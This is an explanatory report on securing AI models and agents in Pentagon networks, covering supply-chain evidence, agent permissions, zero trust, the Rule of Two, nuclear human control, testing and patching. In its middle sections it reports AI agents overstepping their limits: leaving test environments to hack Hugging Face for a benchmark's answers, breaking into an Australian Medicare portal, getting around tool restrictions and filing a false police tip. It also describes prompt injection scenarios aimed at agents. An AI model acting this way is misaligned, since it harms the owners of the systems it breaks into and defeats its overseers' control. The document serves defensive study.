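The majority accepted that Anthropic had good intentions, so the ruling is not evidence that Claude contains a backdoor or that the company sabotaged anything. The department's practical concern is reasonable, but it applies to every supplier. OpenAI, Google and xAI also shape their models through training and could refuse to provide the next version. A buyer can reduce this risk by running a fixed copy on its own servers, under a contract that lets it keep using that copy during a dispute. The copy would keep working but gradually fall behind newer models.

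### Checks a buyer can make

A buyer can't inspect a model as thoroughly as it could inspect a short program, but it can ask the supplier for evidence about how the model was made and what comes with it.

| Evidence | What it helps a buyer find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance records: the original model, the sources of training data and the people who had access | A banned or untrusted model under a new name; weak control over contractors | Poisoned data that the supplier overlooked |
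| Signed weights | Changes made after the supplier signed the file | Earlier tampering and hidden triggers |
| A list of software components and versions | Known flaws in the software that runs the model | Flaws that nobody has published |
| Results of security tests, with the methods | Careless training and weak safeguards | Triggers that the testers never tried |

Provenance matters most when a company builds a product on somebody else's open model, because the company may have fine-tuned the model carefully without knowing what was in the original training data. Large AI companies often treat their data as a trade secret, so a buyer may get only a general description. The buyer can still ask who was able to add training examples and how the company checked them.

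When a flaw like Log4Shell becomes public, administrators can search the component list to see which systems need an update, provided somebody has kept the list current. The buyer should get the key that verifies the supplier's signature through a separate channel from the weights, because an attacker who can replace both can make a false file appear genuine.

Congress has begun to turn some of these checks into law. The defence act for fiscal 2026, enacted in December 2025, bans the department from using or acquiring AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek, its backer High Flyer and certain countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). To apply the ban, officials need to know which model a product is based on, since a supplier could sell a modified version of DeepSeek's open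 model under another name.

Section 1512 of the US National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026 requires a security policy for all the defence department's AI systems, covering data poisoning, counterfeit parts, jailbreaks and unauthorised access. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, the policy was due within 180 days, by mid-June 2026, and a report on threats and protective measures was due by 31 August. Both deadlines have passed, so officials choosing a model should ask for both documents.

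Section 1513 requires a framework for the physical and digital security of the AI the Pentagon buys, which will cover supply chains, tampering, theft and incident reporting, according to ARI, an advocacy group that campaigned for the provision. The Pentagon must weigh the costs of these requirements against their benefits. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that the Pentagon must then add the framework to its contract rules and to the programme that certifies contractors' cybersecurity.

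According to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), the act also calls for a department-wide way to assess AI models, with standards for performance, testing and security, by June 2027. Officials who buy a model before the new rules reach their contracts will have to write requirements into those contracts themselves, including the right to see component lists, advance notice of any change to the model, and enough time to replace it.

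## Deciding what an AI agent may reach and do

On 29 October 2026, WIRED reported that a contractor at the consulting firm Accenture had connected a Pentagon system to a personal account for Anthropic's Claude Code agent. If WIRED's sources are right, the danger came from the access one person gave to an ordinary commercial product. The sources described no poisoned model and no confirmed attack.

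### The Accenture case

According to Bot Mutiny's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Pentagon System to Personal Claude Code Account* (2026), a summary of WIRED's article, several intelligence agencies use the system, and its coding environment runs on NIPRNet. An anonymous source told WIRED that the contractor gave the agent their own login credentials so that it could write code and start cloud servers. This gave the agent administrative access and let it avoid the security checks of a normal login.

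The agent saved code into the system and used the internet for its work. In doing so, it appears to have sent the contractor's credentials, other passwords and a map of NIPRNet to an outside website. WIRED did not name the site but wrote that NIST had identified it as high risk because a flaw there could let hackers steer a coding agent into stealing credentials. The agent ran on the network for two months before anyone identified the agent and fixed the vulnerability.

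The system holds controlled unclassified information (CUI), which can include details of critical infrastructure and nuclear submarine propulsion, though nobody has said this system held either. The source feared that an outsider could now log in unnoticed and called the incident "100 percent a national security threat".

Accenture said the allegations "were thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit", and that it had met its legal and contractual obligations. It did not say who had investigated. When pressed by WIRED, the company did not dispute that something had happened that could be called an incident. The Pentagon said it does not comment on the status of its networks. Anthropic pointed to its usage policy, which forbids customers from bypassing security controls without authorisation.

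Defence staff and federal contractors must report a cybersecurity incident within 72 hours (Constantin, 2026, *A Claude agent ran inside a Pentagon network for two months*). WIRED's sources said that Accenture did not at first report this incident to the government. Matt Triner, who founded an IT consultancy in Washington, told WIRED that an incident like this would certainly need reporting, but that contractors often face penalties for disclosing incidents and can lose contracts. Accenture holds nearly $605 million in Pentagon contracts.

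Much of the story is unconfirmed. The sources are anonymous, WIRED is cautious about whether the data reached the website, and nobody has shown that anyone misused it. A "map of NIPRNet" could be anything from a list of nearby servers to a plan of much of the network. A list seems more likely, since the agent was working in one coding environment. Accenture's denial is also ambiguous, because "without merit" could mean that nothing happened or that what happened broke no rule. Still, the account is specific, and a programmer in a hurry could easily have taken each of the steps it describes.

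Some data would probably have left the network even without the risky website. Claude Code normally sends the files it reads to a model in outside data centres as part of the prompt. The Pentagon has certified the environment that receives such text from GenAI.mil users, but not a contractor's personal account.

### Controls that apply to each step

In their May 2026 guidance on agents, ASD's ACSC (the Australian Cyber Security Centre) and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance recommend keeping a register of approved agents and refusing any agent or cryptographic key that is not on it. This check should have stopped the contractor's agent at the start.

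However, a register does not help if the agent can log in as a person. With the contractor's password, the agent would have looked like the contractor. A physical login key that someone has to touch makes a password useless by itself. But the contractor could still have logged in and let the agent use the open session, so administrators also need to control which programs can run on computers that reach the system.

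If each agent has its own account, investigators can tell from the records which changes it made and which ones a person made. If an agent shares a programmer's account, two months of its work can look like the programmer's own. A separate account also lets administrators switch off the agent without locking out the programmer.

Least privilege would have limited what the agent could do after logging in. An agent that writes code needs to read the relevant files and save its changes in a test area, but it doesn't need administrative access or a view of the wider network. If it has to start servers, administrators can limit it to three of one approved type. A second person can review the code before it goes into the live system, though reviewers may miss a subtle fault in a long file.

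Narrow permissions take administrators more work to set, and programmers lose time when an agent lacks one it needs. This is probably why people let agents use their accounts. Removing unused permissions is easier than guessing in advance which ones an agent will need, so a team could run the agent on made-up data for a week, record which permissions it uses and grant only those.

Short-lived credentials are less useful to a thief if the agent leaks them. Instead of a password that works for months, the agent receives a digital pass for one task, which expires when the task ends. A pass that lasts 15 minutes is useless to a thief who finds it on a website the next morning. However, a thief who steals it automatically could still use it within seconds, and one who controls the agent can have it request another. Short-lived credentials also would not have protected the map.

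Blocking all outgoing connections except those to listed addresses is the control most likely to have kept the data from reaching the website. A coding agent may need little beyond one library of software components, and the organisation can keep an approved copy on its own servers. EchoLeak showed that attackers can sometimes send data through an approved service, so the list should be short.

None of this removes the contractor's reason for connecting the agent. Staff who have seen what these tools can do at home will want them at work, and some will bring their own, much as airmen brought thumb drives from local markets. An approved coding agent in a confined environment would be safer than a ban that people ignore. Contracts should also penalise hiding a mistake more than reporting it on the first day, because an early report gives administrators time to change the passwords before somebody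 uses them.

### Five categories of risk

The Five Eyes agencies sort the risks of agents into five categories and give an invented example of each.

| Category | What can go wrong | Example in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task requires, or someone steals its identity | A purchasing agent with broad access lets an attacker approve payments |
| Design and configuration | Permissions are out of date, or agents are poorly separated | A support agent relies on an old decision to allow access, and an attacker reaches the billing agents |
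| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or follows a harmful request | An agent that installs updates also deletes firewall logs because a user asked it to |
| Structure | An error spreads through connected agents and tools | Agents keep handing work to each other until the system runs short of resources, then accept invented results as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish which agent or person caused a result | Several agents together make a wrong payment, and incomplete logs hide the cause |

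The categories overlap. In the Accenture case, the contractor gave the agent too much privilege, and the shared login would have made its actions harder to trace. The list is most useful for checking a review that has covered only one kind of problem. For example, a team that has carefully tested a model's behaviour may not have asked whose account the model uses.

ASD's ACSC and its partners illustrate privilege risk with the example of a purchasing agent that can use an organisation's financial systems, email and contracts. The organisation checks these permissions only when it installs the agent. Over time, other agents start to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and sends the agent carefully worded requests. The agent changes contracts and approves payments that the attacker could not have approved directly. Nobody raises the alarm, because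 the logs show these as routine actions by a trusted agent.

This agent is a confused deputy, and the same thing can happen without any hacking. Suppose a headquarters gives a scheduling agent access to every officer's calendar. A junior clerk who is allowed to see only one calendar asks when the commander will next be away, and the agent answers from the commander's calendar.

### Checking every request

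A network can prevent many of these abuses by checking each request separately. Engineers call this approach zero trust, because a program isn't trusted just because it is inside the network or passed an earlier check. When the scheduling agent requests a calendar, a separate program verifies the agent's identity, identifies the person it is working for, and allows the request only if both the person and the agent have permission.

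The agent then cannot open the commander's calendar to answer the clerk's question, although it could do so for the commander's own assistant. An action is allowed only if both the person and the agent have permission for it. An officer who may delete records cannot do so through an agent that may only read them.

An agent can apply a user's limits only if it has an accurate record of who made the request. If a clerk gives one agent a task and that agent passes work to another, the second agent cannot apply the clerk's limits if it receives only the first agent's name. The software should carry the clerk's identity through every step, in a form that the agents cannot alter. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly advises security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts, because a valid credential does not establish which actions are authorised.

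Checking every request also creates a point of failure. If a ship loses its link to the headquarters that holds the rules, its agents must either stop or rely on an old copy. Old permissions can be dangerous, as the guidance's example of the support agent shows, but an agent that stops while the crew needs spare parts also causes problems. A reasonable compromise is to let agents use a copy of the rules stored on board for a fixed time, such as 24 hours, and then limit them to harmless tasks.

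Zero trust does not establish that a permitted request is sensible. If an attacker hides an instruction in a document and an authorised officer asks an agent to read it, the agent may follow the instruction and request an action that both the officer and the agent are permitted to take. The request will pass the check, and the damage will then depend on how much those permissions allow.

### Agents that broke into outside systems

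Agents have also gone beyond their tasks when nobody was attacking them. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a benchmark of models' ability to exploit known software flaws. It had loosened their usual safeguards to see their full abilities. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* reports that the agent left its test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets, to get the benchmark's hidden answers.

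Hugging Face said the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. The company had found no sign of changes to its public models or software, but was still checking whether the breach affected partners' or customers' data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not known its agents were hacking Hugging Face. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research analysed how the agents had worked together, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July.

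Experts disagreed over whether to call the agent "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, said it had done what it was asked and cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the word fitted because hacking another company was clearly outside what OpenAI intended, even if the model had no malicious goal. Both views support isolating the test environment. Joshua Saxe, a co-founder of the start-up Abundant Security, suggested that OpenAI should probably have separated it from the rest of the world with an air gap, though he did not know the details of its setup.

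In a similar failure at Anthropic, some models, including Mythos 5, gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests before their release. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports the company's explanation that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. A defence organisation that hires a contractor to test an agent could make the same mistake. Someone should check that the environment is disconnected from the internet before the test begins, rather than assume the other side has done it.

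In these tests, hacking was at least part of the task. The agent that broke into an Australian government website was doing ordinary research on public medicine spending for OpenAI's researchers. Early on 19 June, it tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by Services Australia, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model.

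The agent retrieved public and non-public files, read parts of the server's programs and settings, and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, personal information or credentials, or deleted anything. The portal holds statistics rather than sensitive medical records, which helped limit the damage.

The company's security team reviewed billions of past agent runs and had documented the breach by 12 August. It did not email Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach, and it sent the email to an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

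Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "unacceptable", criticised OpenAI's delay and ordered an urgent review. The government also sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. Officials therefore spent a good deal of time on the breach, even though the agent seems to have taken little of value. An owner of a defence system should give AI companies and contractors a contact who will read a breach warning at night.

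Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes smaller incidents. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and worked around restrictions on data and on one of its tools. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal and said it had notified each agency and briefed the White House.

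Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, once sent a police department a tip about a homicide. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description", according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The tip was false because the model had seen nobody. One false tip takes little effort to ignore, but an agent that could submit false reports to a military intelligence system might waste many analysts' time.

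*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Cutting access is more dependable than telling the model to behave better, but it makes the tests less like real use.

These cases come from AI companies' own research and testing, sometimes with safeguards removed, so they don't show how often an ordinary office agent would do the same. The rate may be very low. Even at one task in a million, though, there would be an incident about every two days if half a million people each gave the agent one task a day.

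In the Medicare case, the agent had already failed to get data from one agency before it broke into another. This suggests a simple control: software around an agent can pause it after a refused request and ask a person what to do next. The Five Eyes agencies similarly recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a human. The software has to enforce the pause because an agent trying to finish its task may look for a way around a refusal.

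### The Rule of Two and a supply agent

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick way to decide which combinations of access are too dangerous. The rule covers three things an agent might do: read untrusted input, use sensitive systems or private data, and change something or communicate externally. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should do no more than two of these in one session, according to the summary in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025).

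Suppose a supply depot wants an agent that reads suppliers' emails, checks stock levels and orders spare parts. This agent breaks the rule because anyone can send it an email, the stock records show which aircraft the depot cannot repair, and an order both spends money and sends information to a company. A hidden instruction in one email could make the agent order the wrong rotor blades or list the depot's shortages in the comments on an order.

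The depot could stop the agent from reading email. Suppliers would enter part numbers, prices and delivery dates in a form, and ordinary software would reject anything that did not fit. The agent could then safely compare the offers with the stock records and place orders. But a supplier could not use the form to explain that a flood had closed its factory and offer a similar part instead, so someone at the depot would have to read messages like that.

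Alternatively, the agent could read email and place orders without seeing the stock records, working from a shopping list that a clerk gives it each morning. The agent couldn't reveal the full state of the depot's stores, but the list would reveal some shortages, and a hidden instruction could still lead to a bad order. Conffab reproduces a diagram that labels any two of the properties "Safe", which is too strong because an agent without access to secrets can still waste money or delay a repair.

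The depot could also let the agent read email and stock records but not place orders. The agent would draft each order for a clerk to check and send. It must have no other way to send data out, including through images or links in its answers that a computer loads automatically. If the depot places 200 orders a day and each takes two minutes to check, the clerk will spend six hours and 40 minutes a day checking them. This arrangement may suit a small depot. It would also be a sensible way to start at a larger one, because the clerk's corrections would show how often the agent is wrong.

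A large depot may do better to divide the work into two sessions. In the first, a model with no access to stock records or ordering reads the emails and fills in fixed fields. Ordinary software then checks the fields. In the second session, an agent that has never seen the emails uses those fields and the stock records to place orders. The depot must not let free text or saved memory pass from the first session to the second, since either could carry the hidden instruction across.

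Even then, the email might contain a false price in the correct format, so the ordering software should limit what any mistake can cost. It could accept only listed suppliers and parts, and reject any order that exceeds $5,000 or brings the day's total above $20,000. An attacker who gained complete control of the agent could then spend no more than $20,000 in a day. Large or unusual orders would go to a person.

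The Rule of Two is easy to remember, and designers must justify each kind of access under it. It is much less useful when an agent oversteps its task without an attacker's involvement. As far as has been disclosed, the agent in the Medicare case did not need sensitive data when it started. It read the public web and communicated with outside sites, which the rule allows, and then gained access that nobody had given it. Limiting which sites it could contact would have been more useful.

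### Approving actions that nobody can undo

The Five Eyes agencies recommend classifying each action by its likely impact, whether it can be undone and the chance of an error. They also say that designers or operators, rather than the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Otherwise, an agent that has misunderstood an action may also judge it too minor to need approval.

When an agent deletes a file, the software can move it to a store that the agent cannot reach and keep it there for 30 days, so that an officer can recover it. Software can also hold an order for two hours before sending it to the supplier, leaving time to cancel it. That delay does little harm for office supplies but may be unacceptable for blood or ammunition. In those cases, the depot needs someone available to approve the order quickly.

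Some actions remain hard to undo. A message sent to an ally may influence a decision within minutes, and a leaked document can't be made secret again once outsiders have read it. Logs need protection because they help investigators reconstruct what an agent did. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend preventing agents from writing to their own logs and having a person review any request to delete records before it is carried out. In their example of the agent that installs updates, these measures would have preserved the firewall logs.

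For actions with moderate consequences, the agencies suggest having several agents approve one another's work. This may catch a random error, but it is weaker against a hidden instruction or a shared flaw, because copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake. A simple program that compares the proposed action with a fixed limit would be a better check than another copy.

### The dispute over sensitive military work

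The Five Eyes agencies tell organisations to limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. The Pentagon's plans are more ambitious. Hegseth's January strategy memo includes Agent Network, a project meant to develop agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.

The US military already uses language models to support strikes. US Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, identifying targets and simulating battles during strikes on Iran, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief later credited Grok with helping to send more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in 96 hours, according to Bot Mutiny. Neither account shows that an agent chose a target and attacked it without human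 approval. A model that suggests targets to staff has less direct power than an agent that can send orders to a weapon.

The agencies are right to be cautious, because agents may take unexpected routes to a goal, their behaviour can change under testing, and one compromised part can affect many others. Methods for evaluating agents are also immature. According to the guidance, gaps in current tests can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. Until these methods improve, the agencies want organisations to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs doing at all, since removing an unnecessary form is safer than giving it to an agent.

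The Pentagon's case for using AI rests on the danger of waiting. A commander may have thousands of reports and a few minutes to make a decision. If a model can find a missile launcher that tired analysts would have missed, refusing to use it could lead to deaths. If rivals adopt the same tools, a headquarters that takes an hour to plan what an enemy plans in five minutes may lose before it finishes its safer planning process.

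This argument supports using AI to find and organise information more than it supports letting an agent act on it. Staff can check a launcher the AI suggests against a photograph or data from another sensor. Most of the time saved comes from the search, and the check may take only a few minutes. An agent that can also change target coordinates saves those minutes but removes a chance to notice an error. The Pentagon may have evidence from its own exercises that the extra speed is decisive, but it has not published any.

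Human review has to be real to provide this protection. If staff dealt with 2,000 targets one after another in 96 hours, they would have less than three minutes for each:

```
96 hours × 60 minutes = 5,760 minutes
5,760 minutes ÷ 2,000 targets ≈ 2.9 minutes per target
```

Ten teams working in parallel would have about 29 minutes for each target, and staff may have studied many of the targets before the campaign, so the calculation isn't evidence that anyone approved a strike carelessly. But it shows why an assurance that there was a "human in the loop" is incomplete without the number of reviewers, the time they had and how often they rejected a suggestion.

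The department's own oversight has been thin. According to Bot Mutiny, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Working Council had no charter and did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Only three of the ten authorised posts for responsible AI were filled in February 2026. Other offices also test and approve systems, but a department that wants to move faster than its cyber agencies advise should have more people doing these checks.

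The guidance is also too broad. CUI is sensitive by definition, so taken literally it would exclude even an agent that files routine personnel forms. Officials who consider a rule impractical may ignore all of it. A more useful limit would depend on what the agent can do. An agent that can only read one set of documents and produce a draft might be acceptable on SIPRNet, while one that can change fuel deliveries could be dangerous on NIPRNet. On present evidence, agents that can release weapons, alter targets or change intelligence records without approval should not be connected.

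### Human control of nuclear weapons

American policy is firmest on nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In December 2024, Congress stated as policy in the annual defence act that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out such a decision requires positive human action. A month earlier, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not agree on a way to verify this.

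The case for this rule holds even if people are no more accurate than software. A nuclear strike is irreversible and could bring retaliation within the hour, so even a very small error rate is unacceptable. Requiring several people to act also makes it harder for an attacker to start a war with one stolen credential or manipulated program. Supporters of automation might reply that a country under attack could lose its leaders before they respond, but the United States has less need to answer within minutes because it has missile submarines that are meant to survive a first strike.

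The word "informing" matters as much as the rule about launch. Suppose an AI system summarises satellite and radar reports during a crisis and wrongly describes a test flight as an attack. The president would still make the decision, but based on a false warning. Anyone who sees only the summary has no good way to discover the error.

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite early-warning system reported several incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. An AI system that combined the satellite and radar data into one confident paragraph could hide that kind of evidence, so officers need to see the original readings from each sensor separately.

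## Testing, patching and monitoring the connected network

Limits on an AI agent's access can stop working when administrators change settings, suppliers release new versions of the model, or attackers find flaws in software that seemed secure. The system therefore needs testing before it goes live, and patching and monitoring afterwards. The Pentagon has procedures for all three, but government auditors have found large gaps in how it follows them.

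### Authority to operate

Before a US defence system goes live, a senior official has to accept its remaining risks by signing an authority to operate. From 2014, the Department of Defense used its Risk Management Framework to make these decisions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) lists the framework's six steps in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). Staff first categorise the system, partly by judging how much harm a breach would do. They then select security controls to match, put them in place and assess whether they work. The official decides whether to authorise the system, and staff monitor the controls for as long as it runs.

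For an agent that orders spare parts, the controls might include a separate account and a daily spending limit. An assessor would try to get an order past the limit, and the authorising official would weigh any failures against the time the agent saves. An authority to operate typically lasted up to three years, and a supplier might replace the model several times in that period.

In September 2025 the Department of War announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace its old framework, which it said had relied too heavily on static checklists and manual work, leaving systems vulnerable and delaying new ones. The Construct has five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. Engineers are supposed to consider security from the first design, and testers are supposed to put the system under stress before it becomes fully operational. Automated monitoring starts when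 the system joins the network, and dashboards warn staff of threats as they appear. The aim is a "constant" authority to operate, based on current data rather than an assessment from two years ago.

This suits AI systems better than the old framework did, because a model can behave differently after an update or after an administrator adds a tool or new collection of documents. But a dashboard shows only what its sensors measure, such as a missing update or a burst of failed logins. It will look normal even when a model leaves an enemy brigade out of a summary.

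The Construct also encourages offices to reuse one another's assessments. This saves a lot of work when two systems run on the same servers. Reusing an assessment of the model itself is riskier, because a test of a chatbot that drafts memos reveals little about the same chatbot with permission to send them. Officials could reasonably reuse the evidence about the servers and reassess the tools and permissions for each system.

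Georgianna Shea, a technologist at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, doubted that the Construct would speed up approvals, calling it "a rearranging of current processes under a new name" in Breaking Defense's *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework* (2025). She wanted penetration testing in the design phase and measurable standards in the build phase. The department's announcement contained no targets that would let outsiders judge whether the new process works better. Shea also worried that security staff allowed to disconnect systems in real time might cut off something vital at a key moment.

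### What testers found in weapon systems

The best public evidence on how defence systems perform under attack is still GAO's 2018 review. Its auditors read reports of the department's security tests on weapons under development between 2012 and 2017, and interviewed officials from nine major programmes. Testers mostly used simple tools and routinely found flaws that could have stopped a mission. A two-person team got into one system within an hour and controlled all of it within a day, according to Federal Times' *Are Pentagon weapons systems vulnerable to cyberattacks*.

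The people responsible already knew about some of the flaws. In one programme, staff had corrected only one of 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment, and testers used the same flaws to take control. Officials said they had a solution but that it had not been implemented, and they blamed the contractor. On another system, administrators had carefully restricted what each user could do, but messages inside the system were unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password.

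Detection was just as poor. One test team worked for several weeks without being noticed, as did another that deliberately made its activity easy to detect. When a team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, its operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. In one case the intrusion alarm detected the testers, but the operators had stopped looking at it because it was always red.

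Several programme officials called the tests unrealistic because the testers had more information and access than an enemy would. The testers and the NSA replied that the extra access makes up for having less time and money than an enemy. That seems right, since one team had only 41 hours with a system that a determined state could study for years. Other teams were also not allowed to attack a contractor's corporate network or enter through classified networks, and none of the tests GAO reviewed covered counterfeit parts.

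These results are quite old, and engineers may have fixed many of the flaws before the weapons reached troops. GAO could not name the systems for security reasons, and its nine programmes were not a representative sample. The review is more useful as a guide to judging evidence of security. Many officials told GAO that their systems were secure and pointed to a list of controls, but testers repeatedly defeated badly installed controls. Anyone approving an AI connection should ask to see test results and ask how long the testers had, what was off limits, how many earlier findings remain open and whether the operators noticed the attack.

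### Oversight in 2026

The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, checks whether new weapons work before they reach the field. In fiscal 2024 it received $10.6 million to oversee more of the fast-track programmes, which skip the usual purchasing steps. By February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of about 110, according to *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026). GAO warned that staff cuts at the office could let weapons reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls". The armed services also test their own programmes, but they may be less impartial because they want to use the equipment.

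The test office has since removed all its public reports from its website. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to object in August. The Pentagon says cutting the office will save money. Allies and smaller agencies that want to learn from American test results now have fewer public reports to consult.

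GAO's audit *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined the Responsible AI programme, through which the Pentagon tries to make its AI systems safe and trustworthy. Seven of the ten posts in the programme's office were vacant, and officials thought they were unlikely to be filled during a reorganisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). In April, 29 of the programme's 64 lines of work were unfinished. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to deal with the staffing and to give the programme's coordinating council a charter. It has been slow with similar advice before. In September 2025, GAO was still waiting for news on an earlier recommendation about identifying the department's AI workforce.

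GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output once it was in use, and four had not identified its operational risks, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). A Marine Corps respondent said the programme's tools were not available on classified systems. An Air Force respondent complained that companies reveal too little about the data and algorithms behind their models.

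The survey's ten projects are too few to represent the 378 that the department had counted by February, which officials thought was probably an undercount. The survey also took place in the summer of 2025, before GenAI.mil opened, so practice may have improved or worsened since. The Responsible AI office mainly provides guidance, while the services and agencies carry it out. Even fully staffed, it would have one person for every 38 projects. A commander who receives a new AI system should therefore not assume that anyone in Washington has checked it.

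### Red-teaming an AI system

In a conventional penetration test, testers look for a way into a system, such as a weak password or a coding error. If they find an error, engineers can correct it and repeat the attack to confirm that it fails. An AI system can pass every test of this kind and still follow an instruction in a supplier's email, because the software around the model is working as designed.

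An AI red team tests how the AI system behaves. Its members hide instructions in documents, try to extract secrets from the model's training data, and watch what an agent does after the network denies a request. They also check whether the agent's tools and permissions limit the damage if an attack on the model succeeds. A thorough review also needs a separate test that uses AI to attack the network, as US agencies did when they tested their classified systems with Mythos.

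DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is setting up a red team to test battlefield AI, particularly in autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft. In laboratories, researchers have poisoned training data, copied models by querying them, and fooled image recognition with printed patterns. Much less is known about whether these attacks work on military equipment in the field, where a camera may be filming through dust from a moving vehicle. SABER's red team is meant to find out, and to combine such attacks with hacking and electronic warfare, such as jamming. An ordinary penetration test looks for ways to break into a system, so it would miss a painted pattern that makes image recognition software classify a tank as a lorry.

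Gray Swan's competitions measure how often hidden instructions work on an agent, and the AI Security Institute's cyber ranges measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. Neither can replace a test of the actual connection, with its own documents, tools and permissions.

Testers also have to repeat their attacks, since a model may refuse an instruction nine times and follow it the tenth. Suppose a team makes 300 independent attempts and all of them fail. An agent that gave way 1% of the time would produce that result in about one case in 20:

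```
0.99^300 ≈ 0.05, or 5%
```

The team can therefore be fairly confident that the true success rate for attacks like these is below 1%. It would need about 3,000 failed attacks in a row to be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%. The estimate covers only the kinds of attack the team thought of, and a patient enemy may think of others.

A good test result is no longer reliable once the system changes. Staff should save the attacks they used and rerun them whenever the system gets a new model version, tool or document library, or its permissions change. They should withhold some of the attacks from the supplier, who might otherwise train the next version to resist those specific attacks. Repeating automated attacks takes little effort, so most of the work is in inventing new ones and investigating failures, which people have to do.

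### Deferred maintenance and 100,000 flaws

Once the system is running, administrators have to keep fixing flaws in the software around it. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who directs DISA and commands the Pentagon's cyber defence command, believes the military has neglected this work. At a conference on 10 September 2026, he said soldiers understand the readiness of a tank, a ship or an aircraft, but for three decades the Pentagon had not treated its networks as weapons and had "postponed and deferred" their maintenance. DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026) reports that Stanton wants operators to stop putting off patches and upgrades.

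Stanton gave two reasons why the delay has become more dangerous. Security staff used to concentrate on critical flaws, but attackers with AI can now chain together several flaws that seem insignificant. He also said that the number of zero-days had risen tenfold. That figure is hard to interpret because the report gives no starting date or source for it. It may count the flaws found rather than all those that exist, since AI finds many flaws that had been in the code for years.

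Public counts show a smaller but still very large increase. More than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). VulnCheck, a security company, put most of the surge down to AI and found that the share attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%:

```
100,000 × 0.014 = 1,400
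```

If administrators knew which 1,400 these were, a team that dealt with six flaws a day would finish in about eight months. Dealing with all 100,000 would take more than 45 years. No single network runs all the affected products, so each network's list is shorter, but a department as large as the Pentagon runs many of them.

Administrators learn which flaws attackers exploit mostly from attacks. CISA publishes a catalogue of exploited flaws, which administrators should fix first, but a flaw enters the catalogue only after someone has used it. Severity scores are available earlier, but they describe how much harm a flaw could do and don't predict whether attackers will use it. An attacker may prefer a moderate flaw in a product that every base uses to a critical flaw in a product that hardly anyone has.

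Even a good method of prediction leaves a lot of work. Suppose a method catches 90% of the flaws that attackers will exploit, and wrongly selects only 5% of the others:

```
Correctly selected:  1,400 × 0.90 = 1,260
Wrongly selected:   98,600 × 0.05 = 4,930
Missed:              1,400 − 1,260 = 140
```

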